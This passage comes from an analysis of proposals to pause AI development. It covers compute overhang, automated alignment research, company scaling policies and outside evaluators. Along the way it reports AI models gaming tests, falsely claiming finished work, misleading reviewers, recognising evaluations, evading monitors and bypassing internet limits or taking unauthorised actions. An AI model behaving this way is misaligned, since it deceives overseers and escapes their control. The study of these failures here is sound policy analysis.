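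The size of any jump depends on the length of the pause. The six-month pause requested in 2023 would have allowed a training run at most about 2.2 times larger, but a ten-year pause would allow a far larger jump unless it also restrained chips and algorithms.

### How much the estimates differ

The disagreement over chips alone is large. *Against argument from overhang risk* argues that a recent hardware shortage is strong evidence against a sharp jump. A shortage suggests that companies could not buy a hundred times as many chips as soon as a pause ended. But one reader replied that Nvidia might release three generations of chips during a three-year pause, each four times better than the last, so a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing power.

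If Belrose's trend held, the same money would buy 2.3 times as much computing power. The reader's estimate compares how well two consumer graphics cards run AI models, and assumes that Nvidia could repeat that improvement every year. Belrose's trend covers fifteen years, so it is the better basis for a forecast.

In another discussion, a commenter thought that a pause covering only the largest training runs would leave about 90% of the overhang problem, since chips and algorithms would improve almost as much as they would have anyway. In the table, about half of the problem remains if chips and algorithms keep improving at the old pace. The commenter's figure is more plausible if companies keep expanding their data centres during the pause, which they have reason to do because they need computing power to run the models they already sell.

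Developers could turn some of that computing power over to training as soon as the pause ended. A company that had used a tenth of its chips for its largest run before the pause could use half of them afterwards, making the run five times larger without new construction. Going much further would take time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* says clusters needing more than a gigawatt of power usually take several years to build. Crusoe expected to take two years to expand a campus in Abilene to 1.2 gigawatts, while Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years. A significant upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years.

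Construction times therefore limit the jump only if the pause also stops construction. A pause that allowed data centre construction to continue would let companies finish several years of building before the pause ended.

### Whether developers could catch up

Stein-Perlman describes two simple models. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and a company that pauses can return to the curve as soon as it restarts. In the other, the company resumes at its old rate and stays behind by the length of the pause. He thinks the truth is somewhere between them but does not know where.

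Developers learn by training models. He expects that a run of 10^28 operations would go better if the developer had completed one of 10^27 a year earlier. Some algorithms become useful only at larger scales, so researchers might not find them while a cap was in force. AI progress also brings in revenue, investment and talent, and a paused company would get less of each.

In the comments under Belrose's post, he also asked why nobody in 2023 had done a billion-dollar training run if larger runs always produced much better models. He guessed that returns fall sharply once a run is more than about a hundred times larger than the runs developers are used to, or that developers could not yet make that many chips work together. Either problem would rule out most of the 3,375-fold jump, but might still allow the 62-fold one.

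Some people expect a cap on computation to push researchers towards better algorithms, because that would be the only way left to compete. Stein-Perlman doubts the effect is large. The people who scale up training runs are not necessarily good at inventing algorithms, and AI companies already have enough money for algorithmic research. Any company that could easily have made faster algorithmic progress had strong reason to do so before the pause.

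*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looks for historical cases in which development of a technology stopped while an important input, such as chips for AI or engines for vehicles, kept improving, and the technology then caught up quickly once development resumed. The study found that this was uncommon. Land speed records showed part of the pattern, but the gains did not last, and few people were working on the records. Something similar may have happened to the American navy between the world wars, but not to the navies of the other great powers.

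A reader of the AI Impacts blog objected that AI may be unlike these cases because its bottleneck may be computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not frontier development stops. In many other technologies the bottleneck is research on the technology itself, which a pause stops. This is a good objection, and it makes the historical record weak evidence about chips, but it applies less to the progress that comes from learning by training large models. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* itself acknowledges that it might be better not to pause now if people knew a pause would lead to rapid catch-up growth.

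### Running more copies

An overhang could also matter after training. A reader of Stein-Perlman's post estimated that OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips, but that one copy can run on about eight. The chips that trained it could therefore run more than a thousand copies at once. The gap widens as models grow, because a model three times larger takes about nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run.

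After a long pause, a company that trained a model able to do AI research could run many more copies of it on the chips that had accumulated. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI, might then go faster than it would have without the pause. This problem is worse in 2026 than it seemed in 2023, because AI systems now do a substantial share of the research at some companies.

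The same development weakens another part of Belrose's argument, that a pause would disrupt otherwise gradual progress. If AI research is already accelerating itself, progress may not be gradual even without a pause, and could produce a jump as large as the one she feared. Stein-Perlman replied in 2023 that because AI progress feeds on itself, a pause would make a rapid takeoff worse, but by less than people would naively expect.

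Some of the extra hardware would also be used during the pause. Belrose pointed out that models give better answers when they have enough computing power to try several ideas, compare them and check their work, so existing models would improve as chips got cheaper. A pause on training would therefore not stop progress altogether, but people would also have some experience of more capable systems before it ended.

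### Limiting what accumulates

Pause advocates can avoid much of the jump by limiting chips and algorithms as well. If the limits in *We're Not Ready*, MIRI's draft treaty and Fithian and Holliday's plan all worked, very little computing power or algorithmic progress would build up during the pause.

Belrose objected that governments would never adopt the ideal version. She thought advocates should judge a pause by what governments were likely to do, and she expected them to leave hardware out. Her objection is strong against campaigners who would settle for a cap on training runs. It is weaker against those who would rather have no agreement than one that did not cover chips, though they may find it harder to get any agreement.

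### Lifting a pause gradually

Manheim agreed with Belrose that pausing temporarily and then removing every limit would make a sudden jump more likely, but he replied that nobody was proposing this. His own regulatory pause was meant to lead into permanent rules. Another commenter thought any serious pause would last until there was global agreement on a solution to alignment, and that objections like Belrose's wrongly assumed a fixed end date.

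Stein-Perlman also suggests planning the end of a limit before it starts. A cap could rise gradually, or regulators could allow larger runs as models passed safety evaluations. Without such a plan, a cap might end abruptly if it expired, a court struck it down, or a rival's breakthrough frightened the government into repealing it.

Belrose had already answered part of this by arguing that even a gradual end would let developers increase computation faster than they would have without a pause. Suppose a three-year cap has left room for a run 125 times larger, and ordinary growth is still fivefold a year. If regulators let developers catch up fully over three years, the largest run would grow 25-fold a year. If they spread the catch-up over twelve years, it would still grow about 7.5-fold a year.

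Regulators could avoid acceleration by letting the cap rise fivefold a year and never allowing developers to catch up. The pause would then become a permanent three-year delay, but someone would have to enforce a limit below what companies could afford for as long as the danger lasted. Belrose doubted that this was politically sustainable. She expected countries outside the pause to start catching up, which would put pressure on participating countries to lift their limits quickly.

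However, if other countries kept developing AI during the pause, the worldwide jump at its end would be smaller. American companies that resumed training might be reaching capabilities that Chinese companies already had. Belrose's fear of a sudden worldwide jump therefore applies most to a pause that nearly every country joins and then abandons, while her fear of losing ground to careless countries applies most when those countries ignore the pause.

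Barnett thought the prospect of a jump could also keep a pause from ending. Everyone could see that the jump would grow the longer they waited, so governments might keep extending the pause, or lift it so slowly that the effect was much the same. Pause advocates who want to avoid both a jump and an indefinite pause need to say how quickly the limits would rise and under what conditions.

### Whether a jump would cancel the benefit

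A jump would reduce the benefit of a pause but not necessarily eliminate it. If a three-year pause left an overhang equal to 18 months of ordinary progress, developers would still reach any capability beyond the jump 18 months later than they would have without a pause. The delay would disappear only if developers caught up completely, and in that case researchers would have spent the three years studying older models.

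Stein-Perlman compares two years of steady progress with two years of no progress followed by a jump of the same size. The second path is worse if time spent with stronger models is especially valuable for safety research, or if governments need to see each level of capability before they can prepare for the next. He told Belrose he would accept a small overhang in exchange for a moderate delay, because he was more pessimistic than she was about alignment and more hopeful about research on current models.

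Whether a paused company can catch up also affects the other main objection to a pause, that a careful company or country would lose its lead. If a company stops for six months and then quickly returns to where it would have been, it loses little of its lead, but the rapid progress may be dangerous. If it instead resumes at its old rate, there is no jump, but it loses six months to its rivals. A critic can argue that a pause would cause some of both problems, but not that the same company would face the worst case of each.

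### What would move each side

Someone who opposes a pause mainly because of the overhang should be willing to support one that limits chips and algorithms as well as training runs and has a credible schedule for raising the limits. Belrose would still object, because she fears that even an enforceable global pause could lead to permanent tyranny.

Pause advocates who want only a temporary cap on training runs would have more reason to change their minds if developers proved able to skip intermediate runs. A company could test this by training a model with fifty or a hundred times the computation of its previous largest run. If the model performed as well as it would have after several intermediate runs, the experience developers gain from those runs would matter less than Stein-Perlman thinks, and progress would be more likely to jump once the cap ended. If the run went badly, a jump would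 be less likely.

American export controls limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, so their progress partly tests whether algorithms would keep improving under a cap on training runs. If Chinese companies kept improving their algorithms nearly as fast as American companies, large experiments would matter less than Cotra's model assumes, and the cap would leave a larger overhang. Researchers would need to separate out the contribution of distillation from American models before either camp could rely on this evidence.

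## Whether safety research needs stronger models

A pause would give safety researchers more time but no stronger models. That could help a great deal if alignment research mainly needs years of careful thought. But researchers might waste much of the extra time if their work mainly needs computing power, AI assistants and experiments on capable systems.

Suppose safety researchers make one unit of progress a year with today's models and would make two a year with next year's. In a six-year pause that starts now, they would make six units. If developers instead continue for a year and then stop for five, researchers would make eleven. But if there is only a 50% chance that governments impose the later pause, and superintelligence arrives soon after the first year if they don't, the expected total is six units, no better than stopping now, and the extra year may itself be dangerous. Someone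 who wants to wait has to believe both that stronger models would speed up safety research a lot and that the pause will still come.

### The record before large language models

Belrose argued in 2023 that the world had already tried something like a pause, because alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on until GPT-3 appeared in 2020. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy and occasionally ran toy experiments in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In Belrose's account, very little of this helped. MIRI, which led the theoretical work, had admitted that its efforts failed, and a research programme that the computer scientist Stuart Russell began in 2016 had proved mostly irrelevant to modern AI.

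The progress she admired came once researchers had language models. Developers learned to have people compare a model's answers and then train the model to give the kind those people preferred, which turned hard-to-control text predictors into useful assistants. She expected a pause to bring back the earlier conditions, in which plausible but false ideas became orthodoxy because nobody could test them.

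A pause that began today would not recreate those conditions, because researchers would still have the models of 2026. Belrose objected in 2023 that a pause would leave researchers with GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well. It is harder to argue that researchers have little left to learn from models that can tell when they are being tested, or from agents that broke into Hugging Face.

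The historical record is also ambiguous, because the field was tiny before 2020 and may have lacked people and money as much as models. MIRI takes the slow progress as a sign that alignment is very hard and may need decades, while Belrose thinks it shows that theory is a poor substitute for experiments. If both are right, researchers need a long time and good models to study.

### What a halt would forbid

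*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes the full text of MIRI's draft agreement, so readers can check which research it would stop.

| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Running existing models | Allowed, but clusters larger than 16 top-end chips must be in monitored facilities |
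| Training a new model with less than 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Training a new model with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only approved methods |
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Forbidden |
| Inventing ways to make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train | Monitored or forbidden, as an international body decides |
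| Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis | Allowed and encouraged |

The restricted topics do not include alignment, but much alignment research looks for better ways to train general-purpose models. Training on human preferences made models both safer and more useful, and Belrose thought the two kinds of progress were almost inseparable. Officials would have to decide which new training methods added too much capability. A member of the drafting team conceded in an online discussion that they did not yet have good answers about the details.

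In the same discussion, a critic who preferred the AI Futures Project's Plan A objected that MIRI was counting only calendar time, when researchers also benefit from smarter AI assistants, experiments on smarter models, computing power, money and talent. He wanted researchers to work with the most capable models that developers could show were safe to use, partly through control evaluations, which test whether developers could prevent a model from doing harm even if it tried. He thought speed mattered because international agreements often broke down in the war games he and his colleagues had run. If a halt might collapse after ten years, research that takes five years is worth much more than research that takes fifteen.

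People defending the draft replied that researchers who needed more computing power could ask the governing body for it. They also thought a deal would take at least a year, and more likely three, by which time companies would have reached the limit of what was safe. They doubted that any AI able to do alignment research from start to finish could be safe to run at scale.

Scher and colleagues concede that automating alignment research might work if developers were far more cautious than they are today, but they call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble". Early systems might not be able to solve alignment quickly, and systems capable enough to solve it would be more dangerous to build. Developers would also have to align the early systems or get useful work out of misaligned ones.

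The critic and MIRI are closer than their proposals suggest. He agreed that the world might need to halt for decades, though he wasn't certain it would, and he was sympathetic to a very long pause in a better world. They disagree mainly about whether any model more capable than today's would be safe enough to use.

MIRI's promise that existing models would stay available has become less secure. Scher and colleagues write that if a model could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control how people use it as well as how companies train its successors. They thought the models of August 2025 had not obviously reached that point, but METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the models of late 2026 may be reaching it. A halt that began now might therefore have to restrict, or at least monitor, the assistants that safety researchers would most like to use.

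### Whether methods carry over to stronger models

Developers can correct a model only if somebody can tell good behaviour from bad. People can usually do this with today's models. But if a model knows much more than the people judging it, they will sometimes reward answers that are wrong in ways they can't see, and training will teach the model to produce more of them. A model that recognises tests could also behave well only when it is being tested. Either way, a method that worked on every earlier model could fail while appearing to work.

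Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that developers can currently test alignment methods reliably only on models weaker than people. They examine a plan, similar to several proposed by other researchers, in which each generation of AI agents helps to align a slightly more capable successor. The agents and their human colleagues also estimate the chance that the successor is scheming, which means pursuing a hidden aim. If the estimate is low enough, the successor joins the research and the cycle repeats.

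Bowkis and colleagues think this plan could go catastrophically wrong even if none of the agents wants to sabotage it. Nobody can measure directly whether a very capable AI is aligned, because that would mean giving it the chance to cause a disaster and seeing whether it does. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and people are bad at judging how much those reveal about behaviour in the world. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but an alignment mistake might come to light only after somebody has deployed a misaligned AI.

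They also worry about how researchers combine evidence. Suppose that, before any testing, a model is equally likely to be safe or scheming. A safe model passes every test, and a scheming one has a 50% chance of passing each. If the model passes ten independent tests, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is also a 10% chance that all ten tests share a false assumption that would let any model pass, the same ten passes leave about a 9% chance that it is scheming.

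Research by AI agents could make the problem worse. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. Agents also make mistakes that no human researcher would think to look for, and they produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry. Bowkis and colleagues collected figures from the companies' own reports on how models behave when a task is impossible. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on the tests in 45% of impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. This behaviour is easy to catch when the tasks are known to be impossible, but in alignment research nobody would know.

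This doubt also applies to a pause, which limits how far it weakens the case for stronger models. If methods that work on weak models do not carry over to stronger ones, ten years of research on the models of 2026 could produce a solution that researchers wrongly trust. If development continued in small steps, researchers would at least see some failures as they appeared. But the steps eventually pass the point where people can recognise failure, and nobody knows exactly where that is.

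Researchers can study the handover without going past that point. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-experts supervise an AI on a task that only an expert can check, then asking an expert how well the non-experts did. Another approach is to have agents repeat research projects whose results are known but that finished after the agents' training data ends. Existing models are good enough for both, so a halt need not prevent them.

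### Claude as an alignment researcher

In April 2026, Anthropic published a direct test of whether a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model. A small model, standing in for people, trains a larger one, standing in for an AI smarter than they are. The score is the share of the gap between the small model's accuracy and the larger model's potential accuracy that the training closes. If the small model is right 60% of the time and the larger one could reach 80% with perfect training, a result of 70% scores 0.5.

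According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, two human researchers scored 0.23 on the task after seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five more days proposing and testing ideas and scored 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues concluded that automating this kind of research was already practical. They think alignment has far more promising ideas than people to test them. If they are right, today's AI assistants could make a pause much more productive.

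But the best method did not carry over well. On new tasks it scored 0.94 in mathematics but only 0.47 in computer code. When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model far larger than the ones in the experiment, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The Decoder reports that the agents tended to exploit quirks of the particular models and data they worked with. Anthropic tried only one simple way of scoring the larger model, so a better version might still work.

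The larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of misbehaviour to reduce in small open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. These included deception, flattery, power seeking and obeying harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each kind for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip and receive a score. The agents shared their results and built on each other's ideas.

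For each benchmark, the score was the share of possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that went from 40% to 70% had therefore closed half of the gap. The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once, and a method scored zero overall if any one of them did not improve. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

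Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The best method for each failure also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They reduced misbehaviour in almost every comparison under Petri, an automated audit that tries to provoke it over several turns of conversation.

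For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

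The comparison favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people submitted one version of an idea and could not revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and measurement error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest-scoring method would appear about 8 points better than it was. Luck of that size would not explain the gap on deception, and the unseen benchmarks and the audit partly check for it. The stronger finding is that agents can cheaply search through many methods once somebody has built a good test.

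Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to what companies would need. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65% of the gap, using only about 2,400 examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%.

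The two models were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index, so this was a small step up. Sonnet 5 was also improving its results on the same kind of Petri audit that produced the final figure, so the result is weaker evidence than one from a test it had never seen. Opus 4.8 is not a superintelligence, and people could still recognise the failures the audit tested for.

Anthropic's role is another reason for caution. The research came out of its fellowship programme, Kirchner works there, and Claude both did the research and checked it for cheating. The company benefits if people believe alignment can keep up with capabilities. Chen and colleagues published their code and benchmarks, so outsiders can repeat the work on small models, but they can't repeat the test on the unreleased version of Opus 4.8.

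Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, but eight tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the winning methods involved cheating. The agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and the researchers warn that a model more determined to maximise its score could manipulate the evaluation itself.

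The researchers do not claim to have automated alignment research in general. They did not test whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks, and the agents worked only on failures that already had benchmarks. They expect that some dangerous failures will be new or too rare to measure, and that others will appear only when an AI works for days at a time. Experiments on those would be slow, so alignment might improve more slowly than capabilities.

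AI still seems to struggle with research that has no clear score. Clubic's *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA* describes an August study, co-written by Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, in which agents failed at open-ended research. The agents gave up promising approaches too early and ignored outside feedback. The study assessed only two papers, and some of its design choices were subjective.

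The August results support a pause in one respect, because all the assistants already existed and most of the models they improved were tiny. Half an hour on one chip is roughly 2 × 10^18 operations, thousands of times below the level at which MIRI's draft would require approval. The draft's limits on research might still restrict the assistants' work, since they were inventing better training methods, and officials would have to decide whether those methods also made models more capable.

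### Signs that methods weaken as models improve

The disappointing result on Claude Sonnet 4 is the clearest case here of a method losing its effect on a larger model. The August methods kept working on larger models, but those were at most 4.7 times the size of the originals. The step from small open models to Sonnet 4 was much larger, so the August results are only weak evidence that those methods would still work after a step of that size. Neither experiment involved a model more capable than the people studying it.

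The trend in detecting misbehaviour is more worrying. In May, Bowkis and colleagues wrote that misalignment in current models was often easy to catch because the models' written reasoning revealed their intentions. By the autumn, GPT-6 Astra's testers could no longer fully rely on either its written reasoning or its good behaviour in tests.

Scher and colleagues had already pointed out in 2025 that models, especially those trained to reason at length before answering, cheated on tasks and lied to users despite their developers' best efforts. They think developers who cannot solve these easier problems are unlikely to solve the harder ones in time. An incrementalist can answer that studying GPT-4 would not have revealed how such models cheat, and that Chen and colleagues have since found ways to reduce similar behaviour, at least in small models. But those fixes would show that developers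 are catching up only if they kept working as models improved.

### Experiments that could settle more of this

Researchers could test whether safety research needs stronger models by applying alignment methods developed using only 2023 models, unchanged, to the best models of 2026. If the methods worked about as well, people who think safety research needs ever stronger models would have less reason to oppose a pause, because work on today's models would probably carry over for a while. If the methods failed, Belrose's argument would be stronger, but so would MIRI's fear that nobody can know in advance whether a method will work on the next model, so the result would not settle whether to build that model.

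Pause advocates who distrust automated alignment could learn more from tests on problems that have no ready-made score. Researchers might hide serious errors in a large set of AI-written alignment papers and see whether reviewers with AI assistance could find them. If the reviewers reliably did, even when AI agents tried to conceal the errors, it would be more reasonable to let agents help align their successors. It would matter that someone other than an AI company ran the test.

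The critic of MIRI's draft would have less to object to if the agreement guaranteed alignment researchers computing power, capable assistants and quick decisions about which methods they could use. MIRI would have more reason to allow somewhat stronger models if control evaluations could show, before anyone relied on them, that the models could not do serious harm. Either change would bring the two plans closer, even if people still disagreed about how hard alignment is.

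## Whether the AI companies' safety commitments can be relied on

Reducing risk step by step works only if developers stop when their own tests show that they should. Shah's conditional pause and Karnofsky's scaling policies both depend on somebody halting a training run or holding back a release at the right moment. Until a law gives regulators that power, the decision belongs to the companies.

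Suppose a company has built a dangerous model. Going ahead would carry a 20% chance of catastrophe, and stopping to add safeguards, as the company's own rules require, would cut that to 5%. If the company follows its rules nine times in ten, the risk is 6.5%. If it follows them three times in ten, the risk is 15.5%, and most of the rules' benefit is lost.

Several companies are close to the frontier, and one careless company may be enough to cause a disaster. If four companies must each decide whether to stop, and each has an independent 80% chance of stopping, the chance that all four stop is only 41%. Evidence that companies often break their own rules would give incrementalists a strong reason to want a legal halt instead, while evidence that companies reliably keep them would remove one of pause advocates' main objections to partial measures.

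### How a scaling policy should stop a company

A scaling policy is meant to trigger a stop in four steps:

1. The company names a dangerous capability and the safeguards that a model with that capability would need.
2. It tests each new model for the capability.
3. If a model has the capability, the company checks that the safeguards are in place.
4. If they are not, the company stops training or holds back the model until they are.

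Anthropic modelled its AI safety levels on the safety rules for biology laboratories. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) explains that a Level 2 model may give instructions for making biological weapons, but they are no more reliable or detailed than the results of a web search. A Level 3 model could significantly help somebody with basic technical knowledge make such weapons. If a Level 3 model lacks the required safeguards, Anthropic has to weaken it or postpone its release. According to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, Anthropic later also required extra security if a model could fully automate the work of one of its entry-level researchers.

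The policy did affect decisions. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. He was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and rivals were preparing their own models. He ordered further tests, which took almost a week and showed that the model was less powerful than the staff had feared. Amodei called the delay "painful", though it lasted only a few days.

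Three months later Claude Opus 4 became the first model to trigger the Level 3 safeguards, and Anthropic released it with them in place. But Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define Level 4, including the tests that would give early warning of it, before reaching Level 3. When Opus 4 came out, Anthropic had published capability thresholds for Level 4 but no warning tests. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic's main list of policy versions did not mention the dropped promise, although a marked-up document linked from the same page did.

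The missing tests probably made little difference to how dangerous Opus 4 was. The episode matters more as a precedent, because the company can rewrite the policy it has to follow.

### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

The third version of Anthropic's safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports and drops the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported the change that month.

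Much depends on what counts as a significant lead. Amodei said in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If a few months is not a significant lead, the condition for a pause will seldom be met.

An incrementalist can defend the change by arguing that a rule that makes a careful company stop alone could increase the overall risk, and that a company that would break such a rule under pressure does better to admit it in advance. But Karnofsky had valued scaling policies as a commitment to stop. Anthropic's commitment now also depends on how close its rivals are, and the pressure to continue is greatest when they are close.

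*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a scheme meant to keep developers from falling behind when they are honest about a failed safety test. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work, and the other developers are told and pause related work too. They resume only after they have analysed the danger and met safety thresholds. In the simplest of the paper's four versions, the scheme is voluntary and depends on public pressure.

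Anthropic made a similar pledge in June 2026, when it offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches, a blog whose author builds software with AI agents, called this "a pledge that never has to be kept" because at least one rival would always refuse. In September, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did reject a coordinated slowdown. Huamani reports that he argued every company already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely.

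### What the companies stopped in 2026

A company can follow a rule about stopping for dangerous models only once somebody notices the danger, and OpenAI learned late of the break-in by its agents in July 2026.

In the following weeks OpenAI stopped work several times. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in its scaling policy. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. This pause comes closest to what a scaling policy should produce, because a threshold in the policy led to it. But OpenAI released Astra in September despite its testers' doubts.

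On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. A month later an agent in a training run got round the limits on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, it then paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools, and stopped running them with tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' late-September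 *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

Anthropic also paused some training for several weeks in the summer. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) traces the pause to two incidents that the company had reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. The pause did not disrupt Anthropic's schedule for long. The Indian Express reports that the company finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October.

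The November delay to the next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, had a different cause. Amodei said he wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He said no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the company moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

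| Restraint | What it cost | Who decided | What outsiders could confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks of some training, and a later start for its largest planned run | OpenAI | The attack that led to it, which outside researchers investigated |
| OpenAI's September pause | Work with tools on its most capable models, for as long as safeguards took | OpenAI | Little beyond the company's own account |
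| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | OpenAI | That the model did not come out |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Several weeks of some training | Anthropic | Little beyond the company's own account |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks before the next large run, while research continued | Anthropic | That it told investors about a delay |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Two weeks of capabilities research with each new frontier model | Anthropic | Nothing so far |
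| Anthropic's hold on new releases | Sales of its newest models | Anthropic | That the models are not on general sale |

Outsiders can see whether a company is selling a model, but not whether it has started training one. Restraints on releases are therefore the easiest to verify, but pause advocates care mostly about training.

Tech Trenches makes this point about the November delay, arguing that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the run begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The blog does accept that the schedule changed. Anthropic had told investors in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The prospectus gives outsiders some reason to believe that the delay happened, but no way to check the dates.

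The blog also complains that Anthropic kept releasing products. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and two more models ten days before it sold shares to the public in November.

It is hard to judge how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks, almost half of a three-month lead, "very substantial". But research continued, and Lifland's model gave a far shorter delay for AI progress overall. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement, but funds that track a share index had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought.

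Anthropic probably gave up more with its earlier decision to hold back Mythos, its most capable model at the time. Amodei wrote in October that the hold lasted from February to June and, by his own estimate, probably used up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it in April, so withholding it from the public did not entirely keep intruders out.

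### What outside evaluators can see

To check a pause in training, somebody independent has to be inside the company. In September Amodei promised to host embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, and OpenAI followed within days. The terms came later and were harder to agree on. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals, and one proposal was for employees to watch the evaluators at work.

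Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was asking only to remove confidential information from reports, not to approve their full text. The companies have some reason to fear leaks. METR, which became Anthropic's main evaluator, disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

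Anthropic published its terms for METR's access on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require it to remove information in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

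Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers, and only METR is in the top one, which has the strongest rights. Evaluators in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions that Anthropic itself sets for evaluating frontier models: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. SecureBio's arrangement does not meet the last of these.

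Writing on thezvi, Mowshowitz credits the companies with letting evaluators in but argues that they have not given them the full access they promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide. Anthropic's own terms partly support him, since an employee working on a model might well know its architecture. Leaving out the architecture could matter for safety, because evaluators would want to know if a new design moved a model's reasoning out of the text that people can read.

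The small number of evaluators is another limit. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says six people cannot audit a frontier company. Anthropic compares its evaluators with bank examiners, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He still prefers six evaluators to none.

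### What the evaluators found

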